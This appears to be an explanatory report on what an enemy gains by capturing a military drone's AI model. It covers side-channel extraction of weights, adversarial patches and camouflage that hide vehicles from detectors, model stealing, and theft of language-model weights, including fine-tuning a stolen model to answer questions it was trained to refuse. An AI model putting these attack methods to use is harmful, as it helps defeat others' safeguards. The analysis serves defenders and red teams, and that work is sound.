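A network multiplies each input by a weight and adds the result to a running sum. If z is the sum, w the weight and x the input, each step is:

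z_new = z_old + w × x

The chip stores the sum as a row of bits, and replacing the old sum with the new one takes slightly more power when more bits change. Suppose the old sum is 5, or 0101 in binary, and the input is 2. A weight of 1 gives a new sum of 7, or 0111, which changes one bit. A weight of 2 gives 9, or 1001, which changes two bits, and a weight of 3 gives 11, or 1011, which changes three.

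An attacker who knows the inputs measures the chip's emissions over many runs with different inputs, predicts how many bits would change in each run for every possible value of a weight, and keeps the value whose predictions best match the measurements. The attacker then uses that weight to calculate the next sum. An 8-bit weight has 256 possible values, and a 16-bit weight between −5 and 5 has about 35,000. The signal from one sum is tiny compared with the emissions from everything else the chip is doing, so the attacker may need millions of runs.

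#### Identifying the architecture

The attacker first needs to know the network's architecture. *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) shows that an attacker can identify which of 15 well-known architectures is running on a Jetson Nano from the duration and pattern of the board's electromagnetic emissions, using one recording of one run. The method assumes that the network is one of the 15 and that the attacker has an identical board to practise on, which a captor can buy.

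In December 2024, Kurian and colleagues at North Carolina State University published an attack that does not need the first assumption. On Google's Edge TPU, an AI accelerator for small devices, it recovered each layer's type, size and other settings with 99.91 percent accuracy, but it does not recover any weights. The attack works through the network one layer at a time, comparing the emissions with those of candidate layers that the attacker runs on the chip, so it also works on architectures he has never seen.

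For many drones, the architecture is hardly a secret anyway, because makers often start from a public detector such as YOLOv8.

#### Recovering weights on Jetson boards

In *BarraCUDA* (2023), Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues recovered weights from the first two layers of EfficientNet, an image recogniser, on a Jetson Nano and a Jetson Orin Nano. The measurements took ten days on the Nano and one day on the Orin Nano, plus one or two days to line up the recordings. Each weight then took five or six minutes to calculate. Some weights needed far more measurements than others, but 20 million were always enough.

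Reading the three million weights of YOLOv8 Nano at five minutes each would take one computer about 28 years, or a thousand computers about ten days. A state could afford that, if the deeper layers are as easy to read as the first two. The team reported the findings to Nvidia, which acknowledged them and recommended that users prevent physical access to the device, but users of military drones can hardly do that.

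Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, made the method more efficient by modelling the power use of 32 parallel calculations together. They recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small two-layer network on an Orin Nano, with roughly 100,000 to 300,000 measurements instead of millions. They chose the inputs and set most to zero so that only one unknown weight at a time affected the result. They also detected weight-related signals from a desktop GPU a metre away, through glass, although a captor who has the device has little need to measure from a distance.

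Horvath and colleagues point out that an attacker may not need to read out every weight. If a developer adapted a public model by training a small add-on, only the add-on is secret. This could apply to military models built on open-weight ones.

These experiments all require a device that will run its model on demand. A captor has to feed it pictures whose exact contents he knows, hundreds of thousands of times, probably by replacing the camera with his own electronics. If the crew loaded the key at launch and the crash erased it, the model cannot run, so there is nothing to measure. A PIN that blocks the targeting function, as on Ukraine's VGI-9 module, has the same effect if the captor cannot bypass it.

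### Why a network is harder to read than a key

The early layers are a poor guide to the rest of a network. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) simulated an ideal attacker who knows the architecture and has noise-free measurements of how many bits change at every step. The team, which includes researchers from the earlier attacks, tried to recover whole trained networks, whereas the earlier attacks had mostly recovered a few weights of networks with random weights.

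| Target | Layers | Size | Noise-free measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES encryption key | 1 | 16 bytes | Fewer than 10 for the exact key |
| Small image recogniser | 8 | 550,000 weights | 5,000 for an equally accurate copy |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million weights | 20,000 for an equally accurate copy |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million weights | More than 200,000 |

A model's depth affects how hard it is to extract much more than its size does. ResNet-18 has only slightly more weights than VGG-11 but nearly twice as many layers, and 200,000 measurements were not enough to extract it. The attempt took about 2,400 hours of GPU time, which would have cost more than $5,000 to rent. In VGG-11, 500 measurements were enough to extract an approximate version of the second layer, 1,000 for the third, 2,000 for the fourth and 5,000 for the fifth. YOLOv8 Nano has dozens of layers, though far fewer weights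 than either.

#### Rounding and repetition

One reason is rounding. These networks use 16-bit floating-point numbers, which keep only about three significant digits. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring numbers are about 0.008 apart. If the running sum is 8 and the next product is either 0.001 or 0.003, the chip rounds the new sum to 8 in both cases, so the attacker cannot tell which of the two weights was used. For the second weight in a sum, neighbouring candidate values already gave identical results for about half the inputs. Late in a long sum, they nearly always did. Ciphers, by contrast, are designed so that a small change in the key changes the result a great deal.

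The other reason is that a recogniser discards information, reducing a picture of thousands of numbers to a word such as "truck". In the deeper layers, many different pictures produce similar values, often zeros, and an attacker learns nothing new from seeing the same value again. Qaiss and colleagues found that ordinary photographs worked better than random noise as inputs, because they produce more varied values in the deeper layers. A captor of a targeting drone would presumably do best with pictures of his own vehicles.

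#### The effect of noise

Even slight noise raised the number of measurements the attack needed about a hundredfold. The team then set the noise at the level they estimated for BarraCUDA and simulated 12.24 million measurements of a trained EfficientNet. The attack got 33.9 percent of the first layer's 864 weights right, and under 2 percent of the second layer's.

Horvath and colleagues had done much better in BarraCUDA, partly because they attacked random weights and partly because they calculated each weight from the true values of the earlier ones. A real captor would have to use his own guesses for the earlier weights, which may be wrong.

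The simulation did not test models that use 8-bit integers instead of floating-point numbers, as many small devices do. Integers add up without rounding, and Qaiss and colleagues suggest that such models may be easier to extract. The network in the Kraken experiment used 8-bit integers, and the attack recovered its whole first layer. The loss of variety in deeper layers should still protect integer models to some extent, but a drone maker shouldn't assume that its own detector would be as hard to extract as ResNet-18.

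### An approximate copy

A model with slightly wrong weights usually gives the same answers as the original, whereas an encryption key with one wrong bit is useless. In the noise-free simulation, 5,000 measurements gave a copy of the eight-layer network that was about as accurate as the original (around 84 percent), although even 150,000 did not recover every weight exactly.

The errors mostly do little harm because the attacker tends to mistake a weight for one close to it in value. The network's arithmetic then removes many of the differences. Rounding hides small ones, and most layers are followed by a step that turns every negative number into zero, so an error disappears when the wrong and correct numbers are both negative. The attacker also cannot recover some weights because their inputs are always zero, but for the same reason those weights never affect the answer.

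Even a partial copy can save the captor work. He can keep the layers he recovered and train the rest on his own pictures. Qaiss and colleagues found that this took much less data than training from scratch. An approximate copy can also help him prepare inputs that fool the original.

### What a captor would try first

A captor would almost certainly start with the storage. Copying a memory chip is routine work for a laboratory, and if the files are unencrypted, as they were on the Molniya computers, he gets the model's exact weights the same day. He would look for standard passwords and open debug ports at about the same time, since these checks take little effort.

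If the storage is encrypted, the captor would probably turn to the start-up software next. He may take months to find a flaw, or never find one, but a flaw that gives him administrator rights lets him copy the whole model from memory, as Naskar did. The same flaw will probably work on every drone of that type until the maker repairs it, which is impossible if the flaw is in the permanent part of the chip.

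A captor would try measuring the weights through a side channel last. This requires a skilled team, a device that runs its model on demand, and perhaps tens of millions of measurements, and at best it currently recovers only part of the model. Nobody has publicly recovered a complete trained network of realistic depth from an edge device this way.

A captor with such a laboratory would do better to measure the key that decrypts the weights than the weights themselves. The device has to decrypt three million weights before it can run them, but it does so with a single key of 16 or 32 bytes, and keys are much easier to measure. In 2011 a team at Ruhr University Bochum used power measurements to recover the key that a Xilinx chip used to decrypt its own design at start-up. Attacking a real chip takes far more than the ten measurements of the ideal case, and good chips now disguise their power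 use. But a captor who recovers the key gets the exact model, so the circuit that decrypts the weights needs this protection more than the one that runs them.

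## Does holding the model make it easier to fool?

A captor who has an image-recognition model's weights can use them to calculate adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that the model misclassifies them. For example, he could alter a picture of a truck so that the model doesn't detect the truck. How much the weights help him depends on how well he could fool the model without them, and on whether the method also works on a real truck filmed by a drone.

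### From a gradient to a wrong answer

The simplest recogniser multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight and adds up the results:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

A high score s means "truck". Brightening pixel i by d changes the score by wᵢd. To lower the score as far as possible without changing any pixel by more than ε, an attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by ε and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by ε. The score then falls by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values.

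Suppose the picture has 10,000 pixels, the average size of a weight is 0.01, and brightness runs from 0 to 1. Shifting every pixel by 0.02 in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2. If the score starts at 1, it falls to −1. With the usual conversion from scores to probabilities, the recogniser's estimated probability that the picture shows a truck drops from 73 percent to 27 percent. A person would hardly notice the change, because 0.02 is about 5 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital picture.

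Random noise of the same size does far less, because most of its effects cancel out. If every weight has a size of 0.01, random shifts of 0.02 typically move the score by only 0.02, a hundredth as much. The attacker's advantage comes entirely from knowing which way to shift each pixel.

A neural network is not a single sum, but for small changes to the picture it behaves almost like one. The gradient then takes the place of the weights. It gives, for each pixel, how much the model's error grows when that pixel gets slightly brighter. Training software already calculates a gradient for the weights, and it can carry the same calculation back to the pixels. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues published a one-step attack based on this:

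x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here x is the picture, y is the correct label, and L is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's answer is. ∇ₓL is the gradient, and "sign" keeps only whether it is positive or negative at each pixel. Stronger attacks take many smaller steps and recalculate the gradient after each one.

### Attacks with and without the weights

An attack that uses the model's gradient is a white-box attack and requires the weights and the architecture. Without them, an attacker can try a query attack, running the model on altered pictures and watching how its answers change. Estimating a gradient this way can be slow. A colour patch of 200 by 160 pixels consists of 96,000 numbers, so changing each one slightly in turn takes 96,000 runs, or 53 minutes at 30 pictures a second. With the weights, a computer calculates the gradient in a fraction of a second.

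He can also design the adversarial example on a surrogate model and hope that it also fools the real one. *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing* (2025) notes that such attacks often assume the attacker has some of the target model's training or validation data and can see its predictions.

Capturing a device makes query attacks easier even if the model's weights stay encrypted. An army can feed test pictures all day to a captured computer that still starts, which it cannot do with an enemy drone in flight. Kuzyakin's centre says it did something similar with the Hornet. Encrypting the computer's memory does not prevent this, but a launch PIN that the captor cannot bypass does.

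#### Hiding a drone from radio detectors

The clearest measurement of how much the weights help an attacker comes from detectors that find drones by their radio signals. In *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors*, Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues (2025) turned recorded signals into pictures and trained five ordinary object detectors to spot each type of drone in them. They then designed a weak extra signal to hide one type, the Mavic 2 Zoom. The table gives the detectors' average precision for that drone, where 1 means the detector finds every signal without false alarms.

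| What the attacker used | Average precision over five detectors |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0.94 |
| Random noise | 0.95 |
| The exact weights | 0.03 |
| One surrogate of the same architecture, trained on other data | 0.49 |
| Surrogates of all five architectures together | 0.35 |
| Surrogates of the four other architectures | 0.52 |

When the attacker had the weights, the attack made the detectors almost useless. Knowing only the architecture helped much less, since one surrogate model with the right architecture did about as well as four with the wrong ones.

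However, the gap may matter less in use than in the table. When Gazit and colleagues transmitted the signal designed on all five surrogates over distances of 3 to 7 metres, the detectors missed at least 99 percent of the drone's signals in 11 of 15 tests, and 71.5 to 90.7 percent in the others. This is probably partly because a detector in use ignores anything below a fixed confidence, here 0.4, so the attack only has to lower the detector's confidence below that. The drones were idling in an office, so the test is weak evidence about a drone flying a kilometre away.

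#### Hiding vehicles and people from cameras

For camera-based detectors, the advantage of having the weights varies from large to almost nothing. *CDUPatch* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes patches designed against detectors that combine visible and infrared images from drones. Most of the *CDUPatch* team work at the Chinese Academy of Military Science. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (Zhu, Ming and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack on the same kind of detector, and *VFACamou* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents patterned clothing designed to hide people from drones. The percentages below are the share of vehicles or people that the detectors no longer found in digital tests.

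| Target | Attack designed on the target model | Attack designed on another model |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles, Long and colleagues (average) | 64% | 51% |
| Vehicles, Zhu and colleagues (average) | 81% | 77% |
| People, Faster R-CNN detector, Yan and colleagues | 93% | 54% |
| People, YOLOv8 detector, Yan and colleagues | 67% | 66% |

The small gap in Zhu's experiment may be misleading, because part of the attack would not work in the field. It moves the vehicle's heat image slightly to one side in a stored picture, to imitate two cameras that are slightly out of step, and a crew with a printed patch cannot do that to a real truck. Yan's results depended heavily on which model the pattern was designed on and which it was used against. Against YOLOv8, a pattern designed on Faster R-CNN worked as well as one designed on YOLOv8 itself, but a pattern designed on YOLOv8 was much weaker against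 Faster R-CNN.

Query attacks can also come close to white-box ones. *ColorFD* (Guo, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) hid aircraft in overhead images by placing four single-coloured squares on each. The search chooses only the squares' positions and colours, about 20 numbers per aircraft instead of tens of thousands. The method hid 80 percent of 407 aircraft from one YOLO detector, while two white-box methods hid 78 and 59 percent. Against Faster R-CNN, a version of it hid 95 percent, the same as the better white-box method. An existing query method hid only 43 percent from the YOLO detector and 50 percent from Faster R-CNN.

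The methods use different kinds of patches, so this comparison doesn't show how much the gradient alone helps. It suggests, however, that a captor who can run the model but not read its weights may be able to fool it almost as well as one who can read them. But Guo and colleagues needed the detector's confidence in each object, and a drone module that outputs only steering commands would give a captor much less information.

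None of these teams tried all three kinds of attack (white-box, query and surrogate) on the same task. Gazit's team did not try a query attack and Guo's did not try a surrogate attack, so the value of each kind of access can still only be estimated by comparing different experiments.

### Patches seen from a drone

A digital attack changes the pixels in a stored picture, but an army has to print a pattern and fix it to a vehicle. The pattern then has to keep working as the drone's distance and angle change, in whatever light there is. Designers test the pattern on many simulated views and improve its average effect. In Yan's digital tests, training with people at several sizes raised the success rate from 59 to 93 percent.

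Distance removes the fine detail that many adversarial patterns depend on. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026), each camera pixel covered 5.6 centimetres of the scene, so a decal two metres wide was only about 36 pixels across. If the pattern is 256 points wide, about seven points across its width blur into each pixel. The printer's colour range and the flat space on a truck's roof also limit the decal.

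Shrestha's team built these limits into the design and compared each decal with an ordinary one of the same size. In simulation, the adversarial pattern raised the attack's success rate against object detectors by at most 2.6 percentage points. It did better against some models that label every pixel, adding 12 points on one. The team detected no effect with printed decals, but that test could only rule out success rates above 13.3 percent, so the result is consistent with the simulated rate of 12.1 percent.

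Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, report much stronger physical effects. However, their table of physical results cites a 2022 study by Du and colleagues, so the trials may be older. They tried a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on a car's roof, and strips on the ground around the car. In digital tests the strips worked better, reducing the detector's confidence by 86 percent, compared with 73 percent for the roof sheet.

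The roof sheet worked better than the strips when both were printed and filmed from 40 metres up. It left the detector with 20 to 34 percent of its normal confidence, while the strips left it with 43 to 75 percent. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips suffer more from small errors in placement and changes in viewpoint, whereas the roof sheet moves with the car. From 60 metres, the roof sheet left 21 percent in shade but 51 and 75 percent in two tests in sunlight. At 75 percent, a detector that normally gives a car a confidence of 0.9 would still give it about 0.68, which is usually enough to report the car.

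Covering part of a car's roof can cause much of the drop in detection accuracy, even without an optimised pattern. In the digital tests, a random patch on the roof cut the detector's accuracy score from 56 to 20, and the optimised patch cut it to 6. A study that compares its patch only with a bare car will attribute to the adversarial pattern an effect that a tarpaulin might also have.

Long's team put foam-board patches 1.2 metres square on car roofs and filmed them with drones that carried visible and infrared cameras. The same patch works on both cameras because its dark colours absorb more sunlight than its pale ones and get warmer, though the heat pattern presumably fades at night. The patches worked from about 10 to 90 metres away, as long as they measured at least 80 to 90 centimetres and the angle between patch and camera was no more than 50 to 60 degrees. The team had designed the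 patches on other models, so the physical attack succeeded without the target's weights. However, the team reported ranges and example pictures more than hit rates.

Other infrared patches use materials that give off different amounts of heat at the same temperature, so they should depend less on the sun. *AdvDyn* (2026) reports 81 percent success with such a patch against YOLOv5 on its test images, and 96 percent on its own dataset after adapting the patch to changes in posture. Patch size and contrast mattered most in that study too.

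Painting a whole vehicle gives an attacker more surface to work with. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) compares several existing camouflage designs in simulation, from every side and at elevations from 0 to 60 degrees. The detector's average precision was 90 percent for a normal vehicle and 13 percent for one of the stronger designs. That design worked much better from 10 degrees above the horizon (5 percent) than from ground level (39 percent). According to the paper, parts without camouflage, such as tyres, can still reveal the vehicle.

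*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) went beyond simulation by placing an 18-centimetre printed car in front of aerial pictures projected on a whiteboard. The detector missed the car every time, but the test used few pictures and included no weather, dust or vibration.

### What DARPA set out to test

DARPA has run two programmes on this problem. Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), which began in 2019, looked for defences that work against many kinds of attack. Its public products include Armory, a platform for testing attacks and defences, and APRICOT, a collection of about a thousand photographs of printed patches in ordinary surroundings. These made defences easier to compare, but GARD did not solve the problem of adversarial examples.

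The newer programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is building a red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses. DARPA says on the programme's web page that researchers have mostly tested such attacks in well-controlled conditions, and that the attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". The physical trials so far fit that judgement. Woo and Lee, for example, report trials that used three cars under the researchers' control, on a side street and in a car park.

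DARPA's SABER programme could directly measure how much capturing a model helps an attacker fool it. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) lists white-box, gray-box, black-box and "hidden-box" access among the test conditions, and says that DARPA will give the red team different amounts of information to examine the effect. The targets are small recognition models on ground vehicles and drones. The red team has to consider several sensors at once, such as colour cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) on the ground vehicles, and colour and thermal cameras on the drones. It can also use hacking or electronic warfare to reach the AI. The programme does not include making the defended systems more robust, although the red team will share what it learns.

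The programme manager, Nathaniel Bastian, thinks work on AI security has focused too much on the model. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, he describes other places an enemy can interfere, including the surroundings, sensors and data links. In a DARPA article, he says "we haven't fully explored" how an enemy could combine different attacks to cause real harm on the battlefield.

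SIGNAL Media describes a schedule of about two years: four months of planning, nine months of exercises with ground vehicles, nine months with drones, and a final stage for writing up the lessons. *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026) reported in February that BAE Systems had won a $3.9 million contract for the work. If the schedule started around then, the drone exercises would begin in spring 2027. DARPA is not known to have published any results. Much of the work is classified Secret, so outsiders may never see the comparison between levels of access.

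### How much capture adds

One argument that capture adds little is that many military detectors are built from public ones, so an enemy can download a similar model and practise on it. *AdvSerial* (2026), which attacked pedestrian detectors for roadside cameras, found that a patch designed on YOLOv5 hid 87 percent of people from YOLOv2. The patches transferred much less well between families of detectors, but if a drone maker starts from YOLO, the enemy can probably guess which family to use.

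A much larger comparison, *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026), supports this. It tested 60 detectors of faked images in 3,540 pairings. Attacks transferred better when two models shared training data or a backbone, the part that extracts features from the picture. Two models built on the same public base model can share both. The paper concludes that hiding a model's details does not make it robust, and warns that even if attacks built with one surrogate rarely succeed, attacks built with another may. Deepfake detectors do a different job from a drone's model, but the warning applies to any army that tests its model against only one likely surrogate.

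On this view, having the weights improves an attack, but distance, light and printing then weaken it. The decals in Shrestha's trial suggest that this loss is often larger than the gain from the weights.

But a captor can learn things from a captured device that he can't learn from a public detector. A public detector doesn't include the military's own target classes. Ukrainian investigators learned from the Molniya's code what the drone was looking for. A public detector also doesn't reveal the confidence threshold at which the weapon acts. Suppose a net over a truck reduces the detector's confidence from 0.9 to 0.45. The net protects the truck if the threshold is 0.5 but not if it is 0.4. In Long's tests against YOLOv5, the same patch hid 64 percent of vehicles at a threshold of 0.3 and 76 percent at 0.7.

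The captor can also find blind spots that don't require an adversarial pattern. In the camouflage simulation, the detector's average precision for an ordinary, unpainted vehicle fell from 98 percent at ground level to 45 percent at an elevation of 60 degrees. A captor who finds such a gap in a drone's model can look for postures, covers or parking places that exploit it, which cost much less than repainting a battalion.

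Unlimited testing may be the captor's greatest advantage, because attacks developed on surrogate models are unreliable. When Gazit's team used surrogates to hide a Mavic Pro instead of a Mavic 2 Zoom, average precision was 0.23 on one detector and 0.92 on another. An army with only surrogates would not know whether its attack worked until the drones arrived, while an army with the captured model could test it beforehand. If one decoy design in ten works, testing 50 independent designs gives a 99.5 percent chance of finding at least one that does.

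This argument is stronger for decoys, covers and movement than for printed adversarial patterns. Qaiss and colleagues note that an approximate copy can serve as a surrogate, so the captor may not need the exact weights.

None of this hides a vehicle from people, and human pilots still fly most FPV drones. A bright patterned board on a roof may hide a truck from an automatic detector but attract a pilot's attention. Attackers can make a patch blend in, but that makes it less effective against the detector. In Zhu's experiment, adding camouflage to a basic patch reduced its success rate from 53 to 44 percent, and the team recovered the loss only by adding the shift in the heat image, which a real patch cannot produce.

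### Retraining, mixed fleets and extra sensors

An owner who knows that the enemy has a drone can retrain the model, so that the captor's tests apply to an old version. Gazit's experiment gives some indirect evidence of how much this helps. An attack designed on a model with the same architecture but different training data left the target model with an average precision of 0.49, compared with 0.03 for an attack designed on the target's exact weights. If retraining changed the model as much as using different training data did, it would undo about half of the damage. Most owners will instead adjust the old weights with a little new data, and the deepfake results suggest that old attacks will then transfer better to the updated model.

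Retraining a small detector usually takes little computing time, but the owner also has to collect and label new pictures, test the new model and load it onto every drone, including those in crates near the front. The enemy, in turn, has to strip hundreds of vehicles of patterns and covers that no longer work. Retraining therefore hurts the enemy most when he has invested in paint and printed boards, and least when he has learned something general, such as which kinds of target the drones attack.

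In adversarial training, the owner attacks the model during training and teaches it the right answers for the altered pictures. This reduced the success rate of Zhu's attack from 78 to 52 percent, while cleaning the picture before detection or filtering noise inside the network reduced it only to 73 to 75 percent. Adversarial training with ten attack steps per picture takes about eleven times as much computation as ordinary training. It also often makes the model somewhat less accurate on ordinary pictures, and it works best against attacks that resemble the ones used in training.

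If a fleet uses several models, one captured drone reveals only some of them. With Long's average figures, a patch designed against one of three equally common detectors would hide 64 percent of vehicles from that third of the fleet and 51 percent from the rest, or 55 percent overall. If the whole fleet used one model, the patch would hide 64 percent, so using three helps the owner by only nine percentage points.

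Mixing very different architectures can give better protection. In *AdvSerial*, patches designed on YOLO models hid only 4 to 30 percent of people from Faster R-CNN. They hid 16 to 62 percent from D-DETR, a transformer-based detector, but patches designed on D-DETR hid about 74 percent of people from YOLO models. A mixed fleet can therefore lose much of its benefit if the first drone captured runs a model whose patches transfer well to the others, and a captor who has captured all the models can design one patch against several of them. The owner also has to train, test and update every model separately, and Faster R-CNN is usually too slow to be attractive for a small drone.

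Extra sensors force the attacker to fool more than one kind of measurement. In Long's tests on one set of drone images, a patch designed only for visible light hid 22 to 33 percent of vehicles from detectors that also used infrared, while the patch designed for both hid 58 to 70 percent. Adding an infrared camera stops many simple attacks but not an enemy who has prepared for it, and an enemy who captures a drone can learn which sensors it uses. A thermal camera can easily cost more than the $50 to $100 targeting module it supports, and training requires matching images from both cameras. Lidar would also measure shape, which a flat printed pattern barely changes, but it is heavier and even more expensive.

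A less demanding check, one of the defences that Woo and Lee suggest, compares successive frames from the same camera. Suppose a patch hides a truck in 80 percent of frames. If the frames were independent, a drone would have an 89 percent chance of detecting the truck at least once in ten frames. Real frames a thirtieth of a second apart are nearly identical, so the gain is smaller until the drone's angle or distance changes. Software can take advantage of that change by remembering a single detection and continuing to steer towards it, but it will also pursue more false alarms.

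## Can a captor copy the model or recover its training data?

A captor who has extracted a model's weights can use the model in their own weapons. They can also search it for traces of the pictures or documents used to train it. A small target detector is rarely worth copying and reveals little about its training data, but a language model from a command-post server may be worth copying and may reveal valuable training data.

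### Running, adapting and imitating a model

The captor's simplest option is to run the captured file unchanged. Besides the weights, he needs the architecture and enough computing power. A captured drone usually supplies both, because its onboard computer runs the model. In a report on protecting the weights of the most advanced models, RAND (2024) points out that a thief might also infer the architecture from the structure of the weights.

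The file may not run on other hardware, however. Makers who use Jetson boards often convert a finished model with Nvidia's TensorRT software, and by default the converted file works only with one type of graphics processor and one version of TensorRT. This is little obstacle to an army that buys the same boards. Calibre Defence, a defence news site, notes that Western companies such as Helsing and Skydio use the Jetson, as does Russia's V2U drone. The captor also needs the program that prepares the pictures for the model and turns its output into steering commands. Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics* reports that Russian forces took a Hornet apart but lacked the software that makes it work.

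A different camera can make the model less accurate. Suppose a drone's camera points straight down from 100 metres with a 30-degree field of view, and the model receives images 640 pixels wide. A seven-metre truck would be about 84 pixels long. With a 90-degree view, it would be only 22 pixels long, and a detector that has rarely seen such small trucks will probably miss many of them. A model trained on daylight images will do even worse with a thermal camera.

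A captor would have more trouble with the target classes, since most of them describe its own equipment. But infantry and civilian cars look much the same on both sides, so those classes are still useful to it.

The captor can fix both problems by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on labelled pictures from his own camera. He keeps the early layers, which detect edges and shapes, and replaces the final layer with one for his own list of targets. Fine-tuning requires weights in a form that training software accepts. TensorRT merges layers and may round the weights to 8 bits, so engineers first have to fit the weights back into the original layout. That layout is public if the model is a version of YOLO.

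But if the model is a version of YOLO, a free object detector, the captor could have downloaded the original. DroneXL reports that the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law built its target recognition on YOLO, and that more than 50 military units use its $70 modules. Qaiss and colleagues measured how much a partial copy saves compared with training from scratch. It would save much less for a captor who can start from a free detector that already recognises trucks and people. He gains more from copying a model for radar or thermal images, because good public models for these are scarcer.

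The third way to copy a model, which does not require its weights, is to use it to label pictures and then train a substitute on those labels. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, 2025) calls this model stealing. Developers who do it with their own models call it distillation. *MEAOD* (2023) applied the attack to object detectors. A captor could use it on a locked device that still runs its model. At 30 pictures a second, a captured detector would label about 2.6 million pictures a day. One person taking a minute per picture would need more than 20 years of full-time work to label that many.

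The substitute also learns the original's mistakes. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) notes that success is usually measured by agreement with the target model rather than by accuracy. If a detector misses 30 percent of targets, a substitute trained only on its answers learns to miss mostly the same ones. A module that outputs only steering commands gives the captor at most one direction per picture and no labels for the objects in it.

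Asking more questions does not always produce a more capable copy, at least with language models. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) raised the number of questions from 100 to 10,000 for four ways of copying a language model. The copies' abilities improved slightly with one method, stayed about the same with another and declined with the other two.

### Why footage is worth more than a detector

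Good training data is much harder to get than a good detector. *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, describes Avengers Labs, the protected platform where drone makers train their models. The platform holds 5 million annotated frames, mostly from the Delta system, and the ministry says private companies could hardly build anything comparable.

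Raw footage is plentiful, but footage that somebody has searched for useful moments and labelled is scarce. OCHI, a nonprofit Ukrainian system that collects video from more than 15,000 drone crews, had gathered 2 million hours by December 2024, according to The Japan Times (2024). Five million frames are only about 46 hours of video at 30 frames a second, but labelling them at a minute per frame would take one person about 42 years of full-time work.

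Enabled Intelligence is selling this labour along with its 500,000 hours of footage from Ukraine. DefenseScoop's *Data from 'half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage'* (2026) reports that the collection is already labelled and checked, and is available to approved users in the United States, Ukraine and NATO countries. Peter Kant, the company's chief executive, told DefenseScoop that such data is valuable only once someone has made it usable. He has an obvious interest in that view, but the arithmetic supports it.

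Russia has its own combat footage for training AI. Militarnyi's *Russia Gives Drone Developers Access to a Large Video Dataset* reported in October 2026 that the Russian defence ministry runs a service with combat video from FPV, multicopter and fixed-wing drones. More than 40 organisations use it to train AI. The ministry has also drawn up a standard classifier so that developers label targets in the same way, and the service checks the results they send back. The number of users does not prove that the labels are good, but the footage presumably shows Ukrainian equipment through Russian cameras. A Russian weapon needs such data, and a captured Ukrainian detector cannot provide it.

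A captured detector would therefore be least useful to a well-supplied army like Russia's. It would be more useful to an armed group that has no dataset of its own, provided the group fights the same kind of enemy as the model's original owner.

### When the weights are the prize

A large language model's weights can be worth more than anything else on the server. According to RAND's 2024 report, training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model.

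Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 ways to attack weights and five levels of security against them. It summarizes a RAND report that the security company's chief executive co-wrote. RAND wrote these levels for AI companies that keep their models on their own premises, and expected the size of the weights, which can reach terabytes, to make theft easier to notice. Size doesn't protect the weights once the enemy has the server, because a trillion weights at half a byte each fit on one drive that a soldier can carry in a pocket. The captured machine also includes the processors that run them.

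RAND leaves out models that anyone can download, because guarding one copy of a public file has no value. This exception covers some models built for the field. For *EdgeRunner 20B*, FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites, for use on devices with no network connection. The fine-tuned model matched or beat GPT-5 on most of their own military tests. A captor would gain only the fine-tuning, and could repeat some of it if the documents are public.

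A closed commercial model would be a much greater loss, because the captor could not get it any other way and nobody could take it back. He could also fine-tune it to answer questions that its developer had trained it to refuse. RAND has since extended its framework to "algorithmic insights", the ideas that go into building a model. The captor would get only some of these, because the server holds the architecture but not most of the training methods.

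### How much data fits in a model

Ukraine guards its footage far more closely than the models trained on it. British companies may now use Avengers Labs too, but they cannot remove the data either. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, reports that the ministry also anonymises the footage and delays its release. The British government calls the collection a "goldmine of battlefield data", according to Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*. The finished models leave the platform on drones, some of which Russia captures. These restrictions protect the footage only if a captor cannot recover it from the model.

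A captor mostly cannot recover the training data from a small detector, because the model is too small to hold it. Three million weights at 2 bytes each take up 6 megabytes. If the owner trained the model on 100,000 pictures of one megabyte each, or 100 gigabytes in total, the model has only 60 bytes for each picture.

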